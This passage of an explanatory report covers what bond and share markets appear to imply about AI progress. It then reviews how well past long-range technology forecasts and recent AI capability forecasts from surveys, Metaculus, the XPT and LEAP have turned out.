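The fall in yields is the opposite of what the simple growth argument predicts, unless the models were disappointing. To check whether they were, Andrews and Farboodi looked at Metaculus's median date for the arrival of general AI. The date moved earlier with 17 of the releases and later with 13, and the fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that made forecasters expect faster progress.

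They used three tests to see whether chance could explain the results. One compares the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Another shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards against the release dates, which requires leaving out releases after early July 2025. For these two tests, the table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested:

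| Releases | Window around release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Faster progress | 15 trading days each side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Faster progress | 30 trading days each side | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress | 15 trading days each side | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Slower progress | 30 trading days each side | 0.744 | 1.000 |

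The remaining test ranks the releases by how far Metaculus's date moved and checks whether the changes in yields follow the same order. The match was statistically significant over the shorter window (p = 0.003) but not over the longer one (p = 0.441).

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one. Companies released models so often that every trading day in 2025 fell within 30 trading days of a release, so the analysis has to divide each day's change in yields among several models. Dropping any single release changes the result little, but dropping certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that yields rose around their release.

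The implied changes in belief are also suspiciously large. In a simple model with *γ* at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, enough to cut expected growth from 2% to 0.5%. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the annual probability investors assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. That probability would need to have been at least 2.9% before the first release.

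### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Interest rates could also fall without investors expecting slower growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. Ricardo Caballero suggests a related mechanism, in which AI enriches wealthy households that save much of what they gain.

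Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. This counts somewhat against both explanations, which depend on gains for the owners of capital. But share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest gain, and neither measure includes privately held AI companies.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives a third explanation, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when yields do, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

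None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed Metaculus's date back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest those releases were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 around the other 17.

The direction of AI's effect on interest rates is therefore uncertain. If Maresca's model is right, real yields could stay near zero while investors expected 11% growth, so low rates would not show that investors doubted AI would transform the economy.

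### What share prices can reveal

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn, and profits can move very differently from economic output. If AI developers compete fiercely, AI could save its users trillions of dollars while the developers earn little. A company with few competitors could become very valuable by taking business from others, with little effect on the economy as a whole.

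Different companies' shares also reflect different expectations. A chip maker's share price depends mostly on how much investors expect its customers to spend on data centres. The largest cloud companies also earn money from businesses such as advertising and retail, so their share prices are an imprecise measure of AI's prospects. The value of a privately held AI laboratory usually comes from an occasional funding round, in which a few investors negotiate the price.

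In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) look at spending instead. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

Such profits would be large but would not require explosive growth. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, $760 billion of spending has to earn about $200 billion a year before depreciation. If companies spent that much every year for five years, they would then need to earn about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of US output. Some of that could come from customers abroad or from competitors' existing profits.

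Even for the stock market as a whole, faster growth need not raise prices, because it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If dividends grow at *g* for ever, and investors require the return *r* from the formula above, a share is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times its annual dividend. With *γ* at 1, *r* and *g* rise together and this multiple stays the same. With *γ* at 2 and *ρ* at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% cuts the multiple from 33 to 9. A higher perceived risk of extinction also lowers share prices, which could offset any rise caused by greater optimism about AI.

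High share prices may also reflect demand for insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares because the shares would pay off if AI displaced the investors. They would accept a high price even if they thought displacement unlikely. AI generated the paper except for the preface, which a human wrote.

Investors can also be wrong. In February 2026 a widely read essay imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer demand by 2028, and some observers blamed it for a fall in share prices. Halperin saw the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if an imagined scenario did move the market, that also suggests investors' expectations were not well founded.

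The Bank of England reported that expectations about AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly in the months before its November report. It called the financing of AI increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing can occur when a chip maker invests in a company that then buys its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

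Share valuations still looked too high on some measures despite recent falls, and depended heavily on AI delivering the profits investors expected, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the report. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had warned earlier that month that profits might arrive late. A delay of a few years could ruin a company with large debts even if investors are right about what AI can eventually do.

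## How long-range technology forecasts turned out

Many technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s can now be checked, unlike what today's bond and share prices imply about the 2040s. Reviewers who graded these forecasts report hit rates from under 10% to more than 75%. Those rates depend almost as much on the graders' rules as on the forecasters' skill.

### RAND's expert panels

Structured expert forecasting of technology goes back to the RAND Corporation, originally the research arm of the US Air Force. RAND dates its Delphi technique to the late 1940s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, including the reasons given for extreme ones, so that everyone can reconsider. This keeps eminent or eloquent members from dominating the group.

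The study that made the Delphi method famous did badly. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) published panels' dates for scientific and technological breakthroughs. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins could check 61 of the forecasts and counted 11 (18%) as successes. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) nevertheless credits Delphi with making a generation of forecasts more valuable.

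Some forecasts were too vague to grade with confidence. One was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that the right decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Another was that soldiers would have lightweight rocket weapons by 1984. Soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so Mullins's graders suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

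A later Delphi study did better. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right by 2011. Tossing a coin for each forecast would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

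In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each one on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the rater wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

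The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes this difference to the fact that computer and communications technologies were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

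A 45% hit rate would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had regarded the innovations as even bets. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each one 90% and 45% happened, their Brier score was

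0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time.

### Trends against expert judgement

Mullins's study is much larger than Albright's. It covers 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had picked for their rigour. They contained 761 forecasts precise enough to assess, and the graders established what had happened for 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 of 91 succeeding.

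These are the results by method, leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each:

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Average timing error when the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

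The gap between quantitative trends and expert judgement is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001), but it may have little to do with method. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and population is easier to predict than scientific breakthroughs because many of the people who will be counted are already alive.

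Mullins's grading rule may also favour trends, because it requires a forecast to be right about both whether something happens and when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study that Mullins worked on, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

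Mullins found almost the same success rate at every horizon: 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule for counting a forecast as successful allows larger errors at longer horizons, such as three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one. Fye and colleagues applied the same rule to technology forecasts alone and found that the success rate fell from 38–39% at up to ten years to 14% at longer horizons. Together, the two studies do not establish how quickly accuracy declines.

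Unlike most reviewers, Mullins compared the results with a baseline. A random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. Expert judgement scored below the baseline, though the difference could be due to chance.

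Open Philanthropy commissioned the study but does not find its baseline convincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results. One problem is that the graders treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, one 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the graders counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

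### A more lenient test

The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's own review were much more accurate. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. As in Albright's review, information technology was easier to forecast. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

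The scientists applied a much more generous standard than Mullins did. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had sold it, used it experimentally or successfully tested a complete system by 2020, even if it had arrived 20 years early or existed only as a single prototype that no army wanted. Kott and Perconti had also dropped statements too vague to assess. But they turned hedged forecasts ("possible if research succeeds") into flat assertions, which made the test stricter.

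Kott and Perconti's score also leaves out developments that the five sources failed to predict. They consider this a more profound limitation than the graders' subjectivity. An army can suffer as much from a weapon that nobody predicted as from money wasted on one that never arrived.

### Asimov, Kurzweil and their graders

People tend to remember the old forecasts that came true. In 2014 the press widely praised Isaac Asimov's predictions from 50 years earlier, based on selected examples. To get a fairer sample, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade all the predictions it could find in the nonfiction of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb obtained about a third of their nonfiction.

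Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and the last column shows what happens if these count as wrong:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
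| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive because many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that people would read documents and books on telephone screens by 2014. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, and his easier successes included the prediction that nobody would travel through time. Arb judged difficulty in hindsight. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the writer's average time horizon.

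Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used OpenAI models to regrade one of Asimov's articles. The models gave seven of ten matching predictions the same score as Arb and were generally harsher. This is only weak evidence that Arb's graders were generous, because it comes from a single article.

The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group, the futurists listed on Wikipedia, far more harshly. Luu read each prediction as written and scored Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% (4 of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

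Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who grades his predictions. A business partner of his counted 127 of 147 predictions (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Karnofsky cites a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, where 52% of the ratings were flatly "false" and about 12% were "true". When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction, only three of 105 rounded to "true".

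Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can often foresee non-obvious things, and treats overconfidence as a separate failing. Luu asks whether a statement came true as written, and does not score claims that something "may well" happen. How they treat near misses matters less than it seems, since counting them as wrong lowers Asimov's hit rate only to 35%. Luu would also have excluded many of the vague predictions that Arb marked as right.

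Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what the record means for forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky expects these forecasts to be better than the novelists' casual remarks, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them and state probabilities. Luu objects that a probability adds nothing if it depends on a guess about a subject the forecaster does not understand well. The best forecasters Luu found, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their own field in depth. But Luu chose them from memory and concedes that this brings back the bias towards memorable successes.

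### Moore's law and Wright's law

Like Brier scores, hit rates depend on how hard the questions were, so they mean little without a comparison. The best comparison would be with forecasts that ordinary educated people made about the same events at the same time, but the reviewers had none. The next best is with forecasts made by extending past trends, and there are two standard rules for doing this with technology.

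In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Forecasters have generalised Moore's law into the rule that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*mt*)

where *C*₀ is today's cost, *t* is the number of years and *m* is the past rate of decline. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, replaces time with experience:

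*C* = *C*₀ × (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*w*)

where *X* is the total number of units ever produced and *X*₀ is the total so far. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%.

Wright's law and Moore's law agree as long as production keeps growing at its past rate. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years, both predict that the cost will fall to 33% of today's level in ten years (0.8⁵). If production instead speeds up so that the cumulative total doubles every year, Wright's law gives 11% (0.8¹⁰), while Moore's law still gives 33%. Wright's law can therefore account for faster deployment, but only if someone forecasts the deployment. Extrapolations of AI time horizons resemble Moore's law because they depend only on the date.

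Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still misjudge its consequences. Dixon rightly expected telephone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

Energy costs are a fairer test of experts against trends than Mullins's mixture of subjects. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) examined six technologies for which experts had earlier forecast costs. It used Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from the data available in past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models were closer for five of the six technologies, and the experts were much closer for the other.

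Almost all the technologies became cheaper faster than either experts or models had forecast. Meng and colleagues suggest that this happened because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. With only six technologies, whose forecasts may all have missed for the same reason, the comparison is modest evidence that models forecast better than experts. Averaging expert and model forecasts will not remove an error that both make.

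### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

For most of AI's history, forecasters had no cost curve or similar trend they could extrapolate to human-level AI, so they relied on judgement. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If the horizons had been spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 100 years, about 17% would have fallen in that range. They also reported that the dates from 62 experts looked much like those from 33 non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

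The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts found in 2016 that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than something else, such as a model or an argument. As a result, some forecasters, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

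The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on the mislabelled column, but it may partly reflect who makes public predictions. Someone who expects human-level AI within two decades has more reason to announce a date than someone who expects it in two centuries. The surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list. Several people also appear more than once in the data, so it contains fewer than 95 independent opinions. A prediction made in 2012 with a horizon of 15 to 25 years falls between 2027 and 2037, so nobody can grade it yet.

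## How forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

It is too early to check forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but researchers in the surveys that began in 2016 also forecast nearer milestones, and many of the predicted dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, presents these nearer forecasts as a future test of how reliable individual experts are. It also gives a reason for optimism about forecasting, which is that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable.

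### Milestones from 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could manage them within a year if it chose to. In February 2023 a reviewer judged which of them AI had publicly achieved. Allowing a year for the work, this tests the researchers' median forecasts for five and a half years after the survey:

| Probability researchers gave | Tasks | Achieved |
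|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts implied about nine successes and there were ten, so the researchers were not biased overall. Their Brier score was 0.21. Making every date 1.5 times as distant would have worsened it to 0.26, and bringing every date closer by the same factor, to 0.29.

A score of 0.21 is still unimpressive. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would have scored the same, though nobody knew that share in 2016. The grading was harsh in treating any forecast between 10% and 49% as 10%. The reviewer also had to make judgement calls, such as counting StarCraft as a failure because AI could beat most professional players but not reliably the very best.

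AI advanced more slowly than researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Of the seven tasks in the 50–89% group, AI had not achieved four: beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry as well as a person. The six early successes in the 10–49% group included transcribing speech, writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern.

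AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers did worse. Planned Obsolescence supports this with examples rather than a score. Respondents expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Among researchers who gave dates in 2016, the median forecast for an essay that would earn high marks was 2023, so the older forecast was more accurate. Some of the 2022 answers also put at least one milestone years away when AI had already reached it.

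### Metaculus

Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that compiles data on AI, ran a tournament with 100 questions drawn from interviews. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reports in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) that forecasters made 2,700 predictions and had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions settled by then. This beats guessing 50% every time, but it may not show much skill, because a constant forecast of 18% would have done equally well if about 18% of those questions resolved "yes".

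Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the results. The score compares the probability that forecasters gave to the true value with the probability it would have had if every value in the range were equally likely. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than that baseline, and higher is better. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

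To look for bias, Prieto checked where each true value fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should fall equally often in every part of it, and they did when all the questions were taken together. Within individual subjects, though, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but chance could explain that.

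Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the world pays little attention. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

Overconfidence was a clearer fault. When a forecast was too high, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more than half the time. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, this would have happened in only one in five of those cases. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were worse on questions with horizons of about two years than on those with horizons under a year.

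A separate Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 did better. Its forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and 34 of their questions had resolved. Their average score on the 11 numerical ones was 1.766, with no evidence of bias. Because the questions were different, the better score may reflect better forecasters or easier questions.

### The shock of 2022

In the best-known miss, forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores in June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but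 it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. A year later he forecast both scores for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated in his experiment, which must refer to the later forecasts, and that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. Only some forecasters corrected their expectations after one large surprise.

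### The 2022 tournament

The XPT allows a direct comparison, because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about. (QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.)

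| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Each result alone therefore favours the experts' view by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1, but the same improvement in language models led to all four, so their combined weight should be closer to that of a single result.

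Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their climate forecasts less accurate even though it had helped them on AI.

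The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, but they did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average accuracy would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

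Simple rules, such as predicting no change, had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI results, where scores rose steeply. The published averages therefore do not show that a planner should prefer simple rules to forecast AI progress.

In one of the tournament's strangest forecasts, both groups expected the most expensive AI training run by 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. According to a reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts started much higher and came down after discussion with the superforecasters, who moved up only a little. The question won't resolve until 2030, but the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, so the experts probably moved in the wrong direction.

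### What LEAP's panel expected

In November and December 2025, the median expert in LEAP's survey expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, even if scores on later sets of problems are lower.

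The error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62% could plausibly solve five. A question about the best score on any set also favours lucky results. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but it is less certain how badly they misjudged coding ability.

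In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives each group's median for the end of the year, and its median date for 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. Together they imply how quickly each group expected the horizon to double, taking the middle of the year as the date for the eight-hour tasks:

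| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already below that, and the other two groups' medians were above it by half an hour or less.

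The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is a 50% horizon on a new set of tasks, so it cannot show whether these forecasts were right. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about a tenth. Applying those ratios to 27 hours gives only a rough estimate of the 80% horizon, about 3 to 5 hours, so the panel's medians could still prove roughly right.

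Small differences in horizon mean little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people's times would raise or lower the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore a fairer test than a forecast of the level, unless METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. The reanalysis could not check whether it did.

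### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of the large forecasting errors in language, mathematics and coding were underestimates of AI progress. AI researchers, Hypermind's forecasters, superforecasters and LEAP's experts all made them. These amount to fewer independent errors than their number suggests, because nearly all of them resulted from the same handful of advances in language models.

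Outside those subjects, the errors are often in the opposite direction. The game-playing and laundry-folding milestones in the 2016 survey were reached later than researchers expected, and Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power. The common belief that progress on driverless cars was also overestimated rests mostly on individual predictions, and none of the survey's 32 milestones involved driving. However, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers in the same survey did forecast that AI would outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, which can soon be checked.

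People who follow AI closely have also overestimated software progress. Some thought it plausible that time horizons would rise much more sharply in 2025 than they did, and "AI 2027" predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred. After Opus 4.6 did unexpectedly well in February 2026, Cotra replaced an earlier year-end forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November figure turned out to be close to the earlier forecast.

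Forecasters can also go wrong by applying measurements of progress in one field to another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. If horizons double every seven months, a gap that wide amounts to a delay of three to four years.

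### Anchoring on past rates

A common explanation for the underestimates is that forecasters expect progress to continue at its old pace. This can mislead them on benchmarks even when the underlying improvement is steady, because scores tend to rise slowly at first and faster in the middle. Suppose a model solves 7% of problems and its odds of solving one double every six months. Its score then goes from 7% to 13%, 23%, 38% and 55% over two years. A forecaster who saw the first six-point gain and expected the same gain every six months would forecast 31% for the end of that period.

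The LEAP forecasts for 2026 fit this explanation well. Experts and superforecasters implicitly assumed a doubling time of seven months, METR's original long-run estimate, although METR had already measured about four months for models released since 2023. Their forecasts for eight-hour tasks do not fit the explanation, because they did not simply extend the past trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours, it would have passed eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert's date of 2030 requires progress to slow to about a fifth of that pace. Some panellists may have expected such a slowdown, and others may have doubted that METR could measure horizons that long.

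### Distrust of benchmarks

Many forecasters reasonably doubt that benchmark scores reflect useful ability. The models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests include two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Naam's comparison with data from inside OpenAI and Google also supports this doubt.

But thinking a test is a poor guide to real work is no reason to predict a low score on it. Distrust could cause underestimates only indirectly, if sceptics stop paying attention to rising scores. This explanation would fit the Metaculus tournament, where benchmarks were the only subject that forecasters underestimated. It fits the history essays and the Olympiad less well, because neither is a benchmark built for AI.

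### Missing a new method

The arrival of new methods better explains why the errors differ by subject. AI Impacts ran its first survey the year the Go program AlphaGo beat a world champion. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a year later. It is therefore not surprising that researchers expected too much of game-playing systems and too little of systems that write.

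"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. Forecasters who extrapolated from model size were therefore assuming that no better algorithms would arrive within a year.

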